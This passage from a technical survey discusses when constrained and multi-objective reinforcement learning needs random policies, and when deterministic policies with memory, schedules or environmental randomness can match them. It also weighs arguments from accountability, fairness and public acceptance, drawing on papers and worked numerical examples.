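To keep the example simple, the discount factor is 0, so only the first step counts. Let β be the probability of starting on the left, and p the probability that an agent on the left stays there. Runs that start on the right earn 1 on both rewards. Runs that start on the left earn 1 and −1 if the agent moves, and nothing if it stays. The two returns are therefore

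V₀ = β(1 − p) + (1 − β) = 1 − βp

V₁ = −β(1 − p) + (1 − β) = 1 − 2β + βp

A higher p lowers V₀ and raises V₁, so the agent should use the smallest p that satisfies V₁ ≥ 0. For β above ½ this is

p\* = (2β − 1)/β

and for smaller β it is 0, since the agent can then always move without breaking the constraint.

If β = 0.75, then p\* = 2/3. The agent stays on the left two times out of three and earns V₀ = 1 − 0.75 × 2/3 = 0.5, with V₁ exactly 0. The only two deterministic policies are always moving and always staying. Always moving earns V₀ = 1 but isn't feasible, because V₁ = −0.5. Always staying is feasible, but it earns only V₀ = 0.25, half as much as the stochastic policy, and its surplus of V₁ = 0.25 doesn't count toward the objective.

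Szepesvári concludes that restricting the agent to deterministic policies can lower the achievable value by as much as the gap between the best and worst policies. Here the only feasible deterministic policy, always staying, is also the worst policy on the reward to be maximised. At β = 0.75 it earns 0.25 and the best feasible policy earns 0.5, so the loss is the whole range of feasible values. If policies that break the constraint are also counted, the best policy is always moving, which earns 1, and the full range is β. For β above ½, the best feasible policy earns 2(1 − β) and always staying earns 1 − β, so the loss is 1 − β. This is a third of the full range at β = 0.75 and approaches the full range as β falls towards ½.

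Without a₃, the running example behaves the same way. For a tiny positive threshold, a stochastic policy can earn almost 30 on the first objective, while the only feasible deterministic policy earns 0.

### Why the best policy depends on the start

The constraint in Szepesvári's example applies to the average over all starting states. Runs that start on the right earn a surplus on the constrained reward, which the agent can use up by moving right in some of the runs that start on the left. With β = 0.75, a quarter of all runs start on the right and contribute 0.25. The agent moves right in a third of the remaining runs, or another quarter of the total, and these cost 0.25. If more runs start on the left, there is less surplus and there are more runs among which to share it, so the agent has to stay more often:

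| Probability β of starting on the left | Best probability p\* of staying | Best return, stochastic | Best return, deterministic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 1/3 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.75 | 2/3 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 8/9 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

This can't happen with a single reward and no constraints, because the best action in a given state doesn't depend on how likely the agent was to start elsewhere. Under a constraint it does, because what happens in other runs determines how much of the allowance is left.

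A stochastic policy that only just meets its constraint is therefore sensitive to errors in what the designer assumes about the start. If the designer assumes β = 0.75 and sets p = 2/3, but the true value is 0.8, then V₁ is about −0.07 and the agent breaks the constraint. If the true value is 0.7, the agent meets the constraint but earns about 0.53 when it could earn 0.6. Always staying is feasible for every β in this example, but deterministic policies don't have this property in general.

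*Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Tercan and Ozay, 2025) shows how to bound the optimal value for a new start distribution without solving the problem again. Every linear program has a dual, a companion program whose feasible solutions each give an upper bound on the original optimum. In the dual of a constrained MDP, the start distribution affects the size of each bound but not which solutions are feasible, so the dual solution for one start distribution gives a valid bound for every other.

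Applied to the two-state example at β = 0.75, the method gives an upper bound of 2(1 − β) on the return, valid for any β. The bound is exact for stochastic policies when β is between ½ and 1, and too high below ½, where no policy can return more than 1. It also holds for deterministic policies, since they can't exceed the stochastic optimum, but it doesn't show where their return drops suddenly. When β rises just above ½, the best deterministic return falls from 1 to about 0.5, even though the best stochastic return barely changes.

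### How large the loss can be

With one constraint, some optimal policy is equivalent to a mixture of two deterministic policies that differ in a single state. Since the mixture meets the threshold on average, at least one of the two meets it alone. If the agent uses that policy and the other has weight λ in the mixture, the loss is at most λ times the difference between their first returns. In the two-state example with β = 0.75, the infeasible policy has weight 1/3 and earns 0.75 more than the feasible one, so the bound is 0.25, which equals the actual loss.

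This bound is tight enough to be useful in many large MDPs. If the agent spends little of its time in the one state where the two policies differ, their returns will usually be close, so giving up randomness reduces the return only slightly. The small examples are extreme because the return depends entirely on what the agent does in a single state.

With two or more constraints, the argument breaks down, because each policy in the mixture may violate a different constraint. Schmalz and Trevizan, in *Finding Optimal Deterministic Policies for Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path Problems*, describe a trip that the agent can make at one of three speeds. It wants to spend as little money as possible while using at most 5 units of fuel and 5 units of time:

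| Speed | Money | Fuel | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| Medium | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Fast | 5 | 9 | 2 |

The best stochastic policy goes slowly with probability 0.6 and fast with probability 0.4. Its average monetary cost is 2.6, with average fuel use of 4.2 and an average time of 5. Always going slowly takes too long and always going fast burns too much fuel, so the only feasible deterministic policy is to go at medium speed, which costs 7, more than either of the other speeds. Without the medium speed, no deterministic policy would be feasible.

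Randomness can help even more when an objective isn't an expected total. *First-See-Then-Design* (Gupta, Kalampalikis et al., 2026) uses a German credit dataset to study lending decisions that trade the lender's profit against fairness between social groups. It measures unfairness partly by the absolute difference between the groups' average utilities. If one policy favours the first group by 2 units and another favours the second by 2, each has an unfairness of 2. A fair coin toss between the two policies has an unfairness of 0, because the differences cancel before one takes the absolute value. The mixture therefore does better than the straight line between the two policies, along which unfairness stays at 2.

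On this measure, Gupta and colleagues found that stochastic policies strictly dominated deterministic ones that approve every applicant whose score exceeds a cutoff. The comparison doesn't cover every deterministic policy, so a rule that used the applicants' details in a more complicated way might have closed part of the gap.

Measurements on standard test problems suggest that the loss is often small but occasionally severe. *Linear programming-based solution methods for constrained partially observable Markov decision processes* (2022) compares the two kinds of policy in problems where the agent can't observe the state directly and acts on a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible state. Over a finite number of steps, deterministic policies did almost as well as stochastic ones on all but two problems. The exceptions were a small grid world and rocksample, a problem in which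 a rover decides which rocks to examine. Even in rocksample, the loss depended heavily on the starting belief, and the deterministic policy came within 1% of the stochastic one for at least 80% of starting beliefs.

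## When can a deterministic policy match a random one?

A deterministic agent can recover some or all of the performance it loses by not randomizing if it can keep track of time, or if its environment varies enough to substitute for random action choices.

### Taking turns

In the running example, suppose the agent alternates between a₁ and a₂, starting with a₁. It earns 3 on the first objective at steps 0, 2, 4 and so on, and 3 on the second at steps 1, 3, 5 and so on. Its value vector is

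(3/(1 − γ²), 3γ/(1 − γ²))

or about (15.8, 14.2) when γ = 0.9. This dominates the (10, 10) that the agent gets by repeating a₃, although no stationary deterministic policy does. Roijers and colleagues credit White with the general theorem, that a deterministic policy with memory can dominate a stationary one that is Pareto optimal among stationary deterministic policies. White proved it for discounted rewards, but the argument also works for a fixed number of steps and for long-run averages.

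The result depends on the discount factor. Repeating a₃ earns 1/(1 − γ) on each objective. The alternating policy always earns more than that on the first objective, but it earns more on the second only if 3γ > 1 + γ, that is, when γ > ½. With γ = 0.4, alternating is worth about (3.6, 1.4) and repeating a₃ about (1.7, 1.7). Neither dominates the other, because the second objective's rewards start one step late and are discounted too heavily for alternating to match a₃ on that objective.

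Memory also makes planning harder. The usual way to get a policy from a table of values is to pick the best-scoring action in each state, which gives the same action at every visit. Roijers and colleagues point out that this method can produce a policy that changes over time only if the values also depend on time.

### Schedules that reach every point on the line

Action a₁ gives a reward of 3 per step on the first objective, and a₂ gives 3 per step on the second. The two returns of any schedule of these actions therefore add up to 30, which puts them on the line from (30, 0) to (0, 30). To reach (18, 12), the agent must take a₁ on a set of steps whose weights γᵗ add up to 6.

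Let x be the weight still to be assigned to a₁, measured in units of the current step's weight, so that x = 6 at the start. If the agent takes a₁, x − 1 remains for the later steps, and x becomes (x − 1)/γ because the next step's weight is the new unit. If it takes a₂, x becomes x/γ. The agent has to keep x between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), the total weight of all the steps that remain. If it does so at every step, the weight still missing at step t, γᵗx, shrinks to zero, and the schedule meets its target exactly.

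Taking a₁ keeps x in this range whenever x is at least 1. Taking a₂ does so whenever x is at most γ/(1 − γ), the total weight of all later steps. At least one of the actions therefore always keeps x in range if γ/(1 − γ) ≥ 1. This holds when the discount factor γ is at least ½, so deterministic schedules then reach every point on the line.

*The Target Discounted-Sum Problem* (Boker and Henzinger, 2025) derives the same result from the theory of number systems. Choosing between payoffs of 0 and 1 at each step amounts to writing a number in base 1/γ with the digits 0 and 1. When γ = ½, this is binary notation.

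A simple greedy method finds the digits by taking a₁ whenever its weight still fits. For (18, 12) with γ = 0.9, the greedy agent takes a₁ at steps 0 to 7, then at steps 12, 37 and 60, and ever more rarely after that. This schedule is very lopsided, since the part from step 8 onward is worth only about (2.1, 27.9) with discounting restarted at step 8.

The agent can spread its choices more evenly by taking a₁ when x is at least 6 and a₂ otherwise. The schedule then begins a₁, a₂, a₁, a₂, a₁, a₂, a₁, a₁, a₂, and x stays between 5.5 and 6.7. From any step onward, the remaining schedule is worth between about 16.6 and 20 on the first objective, and between 10 and 13.4 on the second.

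An even spread matters when different people benefit from the two objectives and either could abandon the plan. Game theorists face this problem in repeated games, where players could toss a public coin to divide the payoffs. *On the Dispensability of Public Randomization in Discounted Repeated Games* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1991) shows that players don't need the coin if the discount factor is close enough to 1. They can still reach, in equilibrium, any feasible payoffs that give each player at least what that player can secure alone. Under the greedy schedule, by contrast, a player who benefits from a₁ would have little reason to cooperate after step 7.

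In the one-state example, a schedule also has the advantage of returning exactly (18, 12) on every run, whereas a coin toss before each run makes the mixture policy return either (30, 0) or (0, 30).

### Where schedules leave gaps

With a discount factor below ½, the first step weighs more than all later steps together. If γ = 0.4, an agent that starts with a₁ earns at least 3 on the first objective, and an agent that starts with a₂ earns at most 2. Returns range from 0 to 5, but no schedule of these two actions earns a return strictly between 2 and 3. Each later step opens a smaller gap in every remaining interval. After n steps, the intervals that could still contain the return have a total length of 5 × 0.8ⁿ, which shrinks to zero as n grows.

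The schedules still reach infinitely many points, but these make up a negligible part of the line. With γ = ⅓, each step removes the middle third of every interval, which gives the Cantor set. Boker and Henzinger prove that when γ is below ½, at most one schedule reaches any given point. They provide an algorithm that decides whether a given target is reachable for discount factors of the form 1/n, but leave open whether any algorithm can do so in general.

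The threshold of ½ applies when two actions are available at every step. More actions can lower it. If the agent could choose among rewards of (3, 0), (2, 1), (1, 2) and (0, 3), Boker and Henzinger's general condition would guarantee that a deterministic policy can reach every point on the line for γ ≥ ¼.

The threshold for γ is higher when the agent chooses less often. If it can choose only at every other step, the weights are powers of γ², so γ² must be at least ½, which means γ must be at least about 0.71. With γ = 0.9, the guarantee holds for a robot that reaches a fork every six steps (0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53) but not every seven (0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48).

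Memory does not help a deterministic policy if only one decision matters. In Szepesvári's two-state example, that decision is the first step, when the agent has nothing to remember, so a deterministic policy must either always move or always stay. This is why the Pareto front can have dips even for deterministic policies with memory, the class that *Divide and Conquer* searches.

### Averages over the long run

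If the objective is the average reward per step over an endless run, no single step affects the average, so the discount threshold no longer applies. Repeating the pattern a₁, a₁, a₁, a₂, a₂ gives an average of (1.8, 1.2) per step, the same as choosing a₁ with probability 0.6 at each step.

*Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* extends this idea to MDPs with many states. It proves that a round-robin policy is optimal with one average-cost constraint, under the same single-group condition as Ross's bound on randomisation. A round-robin policy alternates in a fixed pattern instead of choosing at random.

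Ross conjectured that a "steering" policy, which uses the whole history to choose actions, is also optimal. For example, it might choose a lower-cost action when the average cost so far is above the limit and a more rewarding action when it is below. It needs hardly more storage than a stationary deterministic policy, since a running average is enough.

With memory, a deterministic policy can even outperform every stationary random policy. *Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Criteria* studies agents that maximise a sum of returns with different discount factors. In some finite MDPs, every stationary policy, even a randomised one, falls short of the optimum by at least a fixed amount, while deterministic policies that depend on time can get arbitrarily close to it.

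For example, suppose one action gives a reward of 3 per step, discounted by 0.5, and another gives 1 per step, discounted by 0.9. The first action's discounted reward is larger at steps 0 and 1, and the second's is larger from then on. An agent that switches from the first action to the second at step 2 gets a total discounted reward of 3 + 1.5 + 8.1 = 12.6. The best stationary policy, random or not, always takes the second action and gets 10.

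An agent that remembers chance events can also use them in place of a coin toss. Roijers and colleagues describe an agent that arrives in a state with total rewards so far of either (5, 0) or (3, 3), and then chooses between a further (4, 4) and (0, 5). Suppose that the two histories are equally likely and that the user wants to maximise the smaller of the two expected returns. Always taking (4, 4) gives expected returns of (8, 5.5), and always taking (0, 5) gives (4, 6.5). If the agent takes (0, 5) after (5, 0), and (4, 4) after (3, 3), it gets (6, 6), which is also the best it could do by tossing a coin in that state. Swapping the two choices gives (6, 6) as well, so for expected returns the history serves only as a coin toss. On single runs, however, the first rule is better, because its smaller return is 5 or 7, compared with 4 or 3 for the swapped rule.

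### When the world supplies the coin

A deterministic agent can match a random policy without memory if its current state contains enough chance variation. Suppose the agent in the running example also sees a number u, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 at every step, independently of everything else, which has no effect on its rewards. It can follow the rule "take a₁ if u is below 0.6, otherwise take a₂". This policy is stationary and deterministic because the same state, including u, always leads to the same action. Its value vector is (18, 12), the same as if the agent chose a₁ with probability 0.6 at every step.

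Reading u also works for a single decision, where memory doesn't help. In Szepesvári's example with β = 0.75, an agent on the left can stay if u is below ⅔ and move otherwise. It then earns 0.5, the stochastic optimum. Without u, it could earn at most 0.25.

A real state rarely includes a number that has no effect on anything, but a deterministic policy can match a random one without such a number. Suppose an agent makes one decision after seeing a number x, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. If it acts, it earns 1 on the first objective and 2x on the second. Otherwise it earns nothing. Acting with probability 0.6 regardless of x gives expected returns of (0.6, 0.6). The rule "act if x is below 0.6" gives only (0.6, 0.36), because it acts only when x is low. But "act if x is between 0.2 and 0.8" gives exactly (0.6, 0.6).

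A theorem by Lyapunov guarantees that such a rule exists for any finite number of objectives. If several people value parts of a cake differently, and no single crumb is worth anything to any of them, the theorem implies that one can cut a piece that each person values at exactly 60% of the whole. The cake corresponds to the range of possible values of x in the example, the people to the objectives, and the piece to the cases in which the agent acts.

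Feinberg and Piunovskiy (2018), in *Sufficiency of Deterministic Policies for Atomless Discounted and Uniformly Absorbing MDPs*, extend this from one decision to a whole MDP. They call an MDP atomless (other authors say non-atomic) if no single state has positive probability, either as the starting state or as the next state after any action:

μ(s) = 0 and P(s′ | s, a) = 0 for all s, s′ and a

A finite MDP can never satisfy this condition, because its probabilities have to add up to 1. But if a robot's next position is a real number with some random disturbance, the probability of any exact position is zero.

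Their theorem covers discounted MDPs with finitely many objectives, bounded rewards and a fixed start distribution. If such an MDP is atomless, then for every policy, however much memory and randomness it uses, some stationary deterministic policy has the same value vector. The set of value vectors that deterministic policies achieve is therefore convex. If a constrained problem has an optimal policy, it also has a deterministic optimal policy.

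When one deterministic policy is changed into another in a finite MDP, switching the action in a single state can make the returns jump, because the agent may spend a lot of time there. In an atomless MDP, the gaps close because the region in which the agent follows the new policy can grow gradually, so the returns change without jumps. With one objective, they must pass through every value between the returns of the two policies. Feinberg and Piunovskiy make this precise by showing that a continuous path connects the occupancy measures of any two deterministic policies. They then add further objectives one at a time, by induction.

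Their earlier work had shown only that deterministic policies suffice if they may depend on time. Stationary policies are harder because changing the action in a region affects every later visit to it. Feinberg, Jaśkiewicz and Nowak (2018), in *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces*, use the theorem to "purify" a random optimal policy into a deterministic one when rewards are unbounded, as in some models of consumption and investment.

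*Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs* (Rozada, Ding and colleagues, 2024) uses the theorem to justify searching only among deterministic policies for tasks such as robot navigation. The paper calls the atomless condition mild because random disturbances are common in physical systems. It also stresses that averaging two policies does not produce the policy with the average of their value vectors. If one policy steers left around an obstacle and the other steers right, averaging their steering angles may send the robot straight into it. A policy with the average value vector could instead steer left from some positions and right from others.

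Although the condition is called mild, it can fail in ordinary settings. A robot that always starts from the same dock begins in one state with probability 1, so a deterministic policy always picks the same first action. Digital sensors also have limited precision. If u can take only ten equally likely values, the rule in the running example can only reproduce probabilities that are multiples of 0.1, and its first return changes in steps of 3. With a thousand values, the steps shrink to 0.03, so the loss is small but not zero.

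### What such a rule is worth as determinism

A rule that depends on an irrelevant reading is deterministic, but it lacks much of what people want from determinism. An agent that follows "take a₁ if u is below 0.6" can act differently in two situations that match in every relevant respect. To anyone who doesn't see u, its behaviour is indistinguishable from that of an agent that chooses at random, and its returns vary from run to run in the same way. Roijers and colleagues suggest that flipping a coin to choose a patient's treatment may be inappropriate, and the same objection would apply to choosing it by the last digit of the patient's arrival time.

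Such a rule has one practical benefit, since an engineer who has recorded u can reproduce every decision, but most programs that use random numbers share it. A computer usually generates these numbers from a starting number called a seed, and anyone who knows the seed can reproduce them. If the seed counts as part of the state, a policy that uses these numbers is deterministic too. Using a sensor reading instead of a seeded generator may be worse, because someone who can influence the reading can choose the action.

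A deterministic policy in an atomless MDP can respond to relevant differences between states instead of using the state to simulate a coin flip. In the example with the number x, suppose the 1 from acting is a cost instead of a reward, and the average cost must not exceed 0.6. The best policy is to act whenever x is at least 0.4. It earns 0.84 on the other objective, while acting at random with probability 0.6 earns only 0.6. The policy is also sensible, since it acts in the cases where acting is worth most. As with any cutoff, two nearly identical cases can get different actions if they lie on either side of 0.4, but a rule based on irrelevant digits treats nearly identical cases differently across the whole range of x.

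The theorem guarantees that some deterministic policy matches the best stochastic one, but not that anyone could explain its choices or write it down simply. If deterministic policies are meant to make decisions accountable, one has to check which features of the state the policy uses.

### When the agent cannot tell states apart

An agent may need to randomise even with a single reward if it can't see which state it is in. The forum post *In partially observable environments, stochastic policies can be optimal* gives an example with two states, 1a and 1b, that look the same to the agent. Action A is wrong in 1a and right in 1b, and action B is the reverse. A right action earns R and moves the agent to the other state, while a wrong one earns −R and leaves it where it is. The agent doesn't see its rewards while acting, since they would reveal the state.

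A memoryless deterministic agent has only two policies, always A and always B. Under either one, it soon gets stuck in the state where its action is wrong. If a memoryless agent instead takes A with probability p at every step, its long-run average reward is −(1 − 2p)²R. This is −R for both deterministic policies and reaches its maximum of 0 at p = ½, so the best memoryless policy chooses A and B with equal probability.

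Alternating between A and B is much better still. The agent makes at most one wrong move, at the very start, and earns R at every step after that. With R = 1, γ = 0.9 and an equal chance of starting in either state, the expected returns are:

| Policy | Expected return |
|---|---|
| Always A (or always B) | −9 |
| Fair coin at every step | 0 |
| Alternate between A and B | 9 |

The theorem that a single reward never requires a random policy assumes that the agent can choose its action separately in each state. It doesn't apply to the memoryless agent, which must use the same rule in both states, so changing what it does now also changes what it will do after it moves. An irrelevant reading u could again replace the coin. An agent that takes A whenever u is below ½ is deterministic and memoryless, and its expected return is 0.

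The discussion below the post compares this example to the absent-minded driver, a puzzle in decision theory. In a simple version, a driver wants to take the second of two identical exits but can't remember whether they have already passed the first. A driver who always exits takes the first exit, and one who never exits misses both. A driver who exits with probability p at each exit takes the second with probability p(1 − p), which is at most ¼.

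## Why prefer deterministic policies where safety matters, and are the reasons sound?

Ruling out randomness usually means giving up some reward, so a designer needs a reason to do it. Roijers and colleagues see no reason to exclude stochastic policies in most applications, but they make an exception for cases like clinical treatment, where choosing at random may be inappropriate or even unethical. In *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, Szepesvári objects more broadly, saying that in many applications randomisation is "just too hard to sell". If a website chooses at random what each visitor sees, people will ask who is accountable for the choice, whether anyone can reproduce it and how to explain it. Szepesvári expects similar questions about autonomous driving.

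McMahan (2024), in *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, gives the example of a self-driving car that randomly changes lanes, and argues that deterministic policies are inherently predictable, easy to implement and good for coordinating several agents. *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Montenegro, Cesani and colleagues, 2025) says that real-world problems often require a deterministic policy for reliability, safety and traceability. Grand-Clément argues that if the states are health conditions and the actions are treatments, randomising leaves part of the decision to a random number generator, which is hard to explain to the practitioners who have to use the policy.

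All of these authors make the point in a few sentences, as a reason for studying deterministic policies, and none of them tests it.

### Repeating a decision and giving a reason for it

Reproducibility and traceability are the easiest to restore, by recording the seed along with the inputs and the policy version. With a log of each draw, anyone can also check that the agent followed its rule, for example that it took a₁ because it drew 0.31 and the rule was to take a₁ below 0.6. A single wrong action shows that a deterministic policy has departed from its rule, but checking a stochastic policy without the log takes many cases. If the policy is supposed to take an action with probability 0.6 but takes it with probability 0.5, an auditor needs around a hundred cases to distinguish the difference from chance.

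Szepesvári accepts that carefully controlled pseudorandom numbers can help with reproducibility, but says that accountability and explainability remain problems. Suppose a hospital can afford an expensive treatment for 60 out of every 100 patients with the same condition, and its policy gives each of them the treatment with probability 0.6. The hospital can explain why the probability is 0.6 and prove that nobody tampered with the draw. But it can only tell a patient who missed out that the draw decided it, because their case was no different from those of the patients who were treated.

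A deterministic policy may not do better. If the state includes only the condition, the policy must either treat everyone, which exceeds the budget, or treat no one. With more information in the state, it can treat patients differently, but the detail it uses may be medically irrelevant.

Machine learning adds another arbitrary element, because several models can be about equally accurate but disagree about individual people. Meyer, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning*, cite estimates of this effect for COMPAS, a dataset used to predict whether defendants will reoffend. The choice among linear models affects the prediction for 44% of test cases, and the choice among decision trees affects it for 69.4%.

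Each of these models can be deterministic. But if a defendant's prediction depends on which one the developer happened to train, the defendant has little more explanation than someone who lost a coin toss, and the arbitrary step is harder to see. Lenders face the same problem, because US law requires them to justify refusing a loan, which may be difficult if an equally accurate model would have approved it. To be accountable for a deterministic decision, a developer has to defend the choice of model as well as show that it was applied correctly.

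### Repeatable but opaque

A deterministic neural network always gives the same output for the same input, but that doesn't explain why it gives that output. Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, explain one part of an agent's behaviour, namely which actions are unsafe and why. Their method starts from a shield, a program that blocks actions that are too risky. A shield is typically a huge lookup table, so it can be almost as hard to understand as the network.

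The method builds the shield by using a model of the environment to compute the risk of each action in each state. The risk is the probability of breaking a safety rule if the agent takes that action now and the safest available action at every later step. An action is unsafe if its risk exceeds a threshold the user sets. The method then explains the shield's decisions with small trees of conditions and consequences.

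Suppose a car is 4 metres from an obstacle, and its operator asks why it may not keep its current speed. The explanation has three levels:

1. The first tree classifies the car's state as critical, meaning that some actions are safe and others are not, because the distance is between 3 and 10 metres.
2. The second tree shows that only braking is safe, because the distance is less than 5 metres.
3. The third tree traces what would happen at the current speed. After one step the car would be 2 metres from the obstacle, and it would then hit it within two more steps even if it braked.

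On a simulated three-lane highway with variable speed, the shield's table had 232,216 entries. A single decision tree for the whole shield had 555 nodes, while the first-level tree had 57 and the second-level trees averaged about 45. Rieder and colleagues treat small trees as a sign of explainability, but they haven't yet run a user study, so we don't know how well people understand these explanations.

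The trees explain why the shield blocks an action, but not why the agent picks one permitted action over another. They would therefore work just as well for a stochastic policy that draws at random from the permitted actions, because they could still explain why each of those actions was acceptable. There would be no reason for the choice among them, but an opaque deterministic network leaves that choice unexplained too.

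### Who can predict the agent?

An observer must know a deterministic agent's policy and current state to predict what it will do. A passenger in a car controlled by a neural network knows neither in any detail. The car may brake at a shadow for no reason the passenger can see, even if it would always brake in the same state.

An optimal constrained policy also needs much less randomness than McMahan's example suggests. Under one constraint, a mixture of two deterministic policies is enough, so a car could pick one of two routes at random before setting out, show its passenger the choice, and then drive deterministically, without swerving between lanes at random.

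A deterministic policy removes randomness from the agent's choices, but the environment can still be random. In one of Rieder and colleagues' tests, an agent crosses a frozen lake with holes in the ice, and each move has a 5% chance of sliding the wrong way. Even a deterministic agent completes ten moves without a slip only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). McMahan mentions a car that runs out of fuel. A fixed route won't prevent this if fuel use depends on traffic, so McMahan also considers constraints that every run must satisfy.

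The argument from coordination is stronger, but it depends on the agents' rules being compatible. Two robots that meet in a corridor will always pass if each keeps to its own right, but will block each other half the time if each picks a side at random. If both always move to the north side, however, they will block each other forever, while random choices would give them an even chance of passing at each attempt. To coordinate, agents need to anticipate each other's actions. Compatible deterministic policies are a simple way to achieve this, but agents can also share a random draw, such as a coin flip that decides which robot goes first.

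### Lotteries between people

Tossing a coin to choose a patient's treatment seems wrong if one treatment suits the patient better, but tossing a coin to decide which of two equally ill patients gets the only available dose is less obviously wrong. In the hospital example, the budget limit makes the policy a lottery of the second kind, because not everyone with the condition can have the treatment.

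Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, argue that fairness in such cases often requires chance. They start from the philosopher John Broome's notion of a claim, which is a reason of fairness, such as need or merit, for a person to receive a good. If two people have equal claims to one kidney, giving it directly to one of them overrides the other's claim, whereas a lottery respects both by giving each person a chance. Broome adds that if equal claims deserve equal chances, it is implausible that a slightly weaker claim deserves none.

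Jain and colleagues turn this into two conditions, that people with stronger claims must get higher chances and that everyone with a claim must get some chance. Suppose three applicants have claims of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 to a single interview. Always picking the applicant with the strongest claim violates the second condition, and a lottery with equal chances violates the first. A lottery with chances proportional to the claims, which are 0.45, 0.40 and 0.15, satisfies both.

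The case for a lottery is stronger when a model has to estimate people's claims. Jain and colleagues report that in a standard census dataset for predicting income, 95% of people have recorded features that occur among both high and low earners. Always picking the highest score may let a difference that is mostly noise decide the outcome.

The same people may also lose repeatedly if many organisations use the same model. Suppose ten employers each interview one of the three applicants. If they all pick the applicant with the top score, the third applicant never gets an interview. If each employer holds its own weighted lottery, the third applicant has about an 80% chance of getting at least one (1 − 0.85¹⁰). The draws must be independent. If all ten employers ran the same software with the same seed, one applicant would get all ten interviews.

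The main objection is that lotteries waste scarce resources by sometimes passing over the person who would benefit most. If the numbers in the example also measured the benefit of an interview, the weighted lottery would produce an average benefit of 0.77, compared with 0.9 for always picking the top applicant. This loss would mostly disappear if the scores were noise, so the case for randomising is strongest where the model can't reliably tell people apart.

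Hospitals have held such lotteries. *Weighted Lottery to Equitably Allocate Scarce Supply of COVID-19 Monoclonal Antibody* describes how a health system with 35 institutions allocated 450 doses of a scarce drug. Compared with an unweighted lottery, people from disadvantaged neighbourhoods received a larger share of the allocations, and Black patients were more likely to be allocated the drug. However, Black patients were less likely than White patients to accept and receive it.

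### Fair chances and fair outcomes

The difference between chances and outcomes also affects how to read results on fairness in reinforcement learning. Siddique, Li and Cao (2026), in *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, measure fairness by generalised Gini welfare, a weighted sum of the returns, sorted from lowest to highest, with the largest weight on the lowest. They prove that some stochastic policy has welfare at least as high as any deterministic policy's. This follows because deterministic policies are a special case of stochastic ones, but the gain can be large.

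Suppose that the two objectives in the running example are the returns to two people, and that the lower return has weight 0.7 and the higher one 0.3. With γ = 0.9, the policies compare as follows:

| Policy | Expected returns | Welfare of expected returns | Average welfare of single runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat a₃ | (10, 10) | 10 | 10 |
| Toss one fair coin, then repeat a₁ or a₂ | (15, 15) | 15 | 9 |
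| Toss a fair coin between a₁ and a₂ at every step | (15, 15) | 15 | about 13.9 |
| Alternate between a₁ and a₂ | (15.8, 14.2) | 14.7 | 14.7 |

Siddique and colleagues apply the formula to expected returns, as in the third column. By this measure, the single coin toss is perfectly fair, because both people expect 15. But on every run one person gets 30 and the other gets nothing, so welfare is only 9 and the outcome is unfair even though both had the same chance. Tossing a coin at every step does better because much of the luck evens out within a run. Alternating is almost as good in expectation and the best of the four on single runs, and it needs no randomness.

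Which column matters depends on what the objectives represent. One environment in the paper involves two endangered species, sea otters and the abalones they eat. A manager who tossed a coin to decide which species to save would give both the same chance of survival, but one would still die out. When several patients need a single kidney, equal outcomes would mean giving it to no one, so a fair chance may be the best that anyone can offer them.

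When outcomes matter, the agent can use memory to correct an imbalance during a run, as in the earlier example where it chose between (4, 4) and (0, 5) based on its past rewards. Two of the three learning algorithms that Siddique and colleagues propose therefore add the rewards collected so far to the state. In the species environment, adding this memory to the first algorithm produced fairer policies.

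The value of randomness also depends on the definition of fairness. Gupta and colleagues compare deterministic cutoffs with policies under which an applicant's chance of approval rises smoothly with their score. On a dataset from the consumer lender Home Credit, they measured how much of the space of possible trade-offs each kind of policy covered when the same rule applied to every group. Randomising raised this share from 0.02 to 0.31 when fairness meant a small difference between groups, but the share was 0.99 for both kinds of policy when fairness meant helping the worst-off group.

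Gupta and colleagues recommend considering stochastic policies "subject to moral acceptability". Their measures compare group averages, so a policy can do well on them even if it gives different answers to two applicants with identical scores.

### What people think of random decisions

Whether people would accept randomisation is partly an empirical question. Few studies have examined how people judge it, and most of the evidence concerns medical decisions. *Lottery or Triage?* (Thomas, Roope and colleagues, 2025), the largest survey discussed here, gave 15,380 people in 14 countries a hypothetical problem in which a clinic has 1,000 nurses but only 500 doses of a COVID-19 vaccine. Half the respondents read that the clinic would allocate the doses by lottery, and the other half read that a committee of expert physicians would choose who got them. They rated how appropriate the method was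 on a scale from 0 to 100.

The lottery scored 37 on average and the committee 61. Support for the lottery ranged from 21 in Chile to 62 in India, but the committee scored higher in every country. The committee would read the nurses' medical histories and pick those most likely to benefit, so respondents may have been objecting to a lottery that ignored useful information rather than to chance itself.

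An earlier study of Dutch students, which Thomas and colleagues describe, comes closer to isolating the dislike of chance. Two patients would die without treatment, and there was only one hospital bed. Most students said the patients were equally deserving, but only 17% chose to toss a coin, and only 36% considered a coin toss fair. Many preferred to pick one of the patients even though they thought both equally deserving.

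Meyer and colleagues asked laypeople what to do when two equally good models disagree about a person. Choosing the outcome at random was the least popular of six options, and leaving the case to a human expert was the most popular. But respondents also strongly opposed using one model and ignoring the disagreement, which is what an ordinary deterministic system does. They seem to have disliked arbitrary decisions, whether random or deterministic.

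These results support Szepesvári's prediction that it is hard to get people to accept random decisions, though being unpopular doesn't make such decisions unfair. The results also concern single decisions about people, so we can't infer from them how passengers would react to a car that chose its route at random, or whether patients would accept a treatment policy that randomised repeatedly over several years.

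### When someone is trying to exploit the agent

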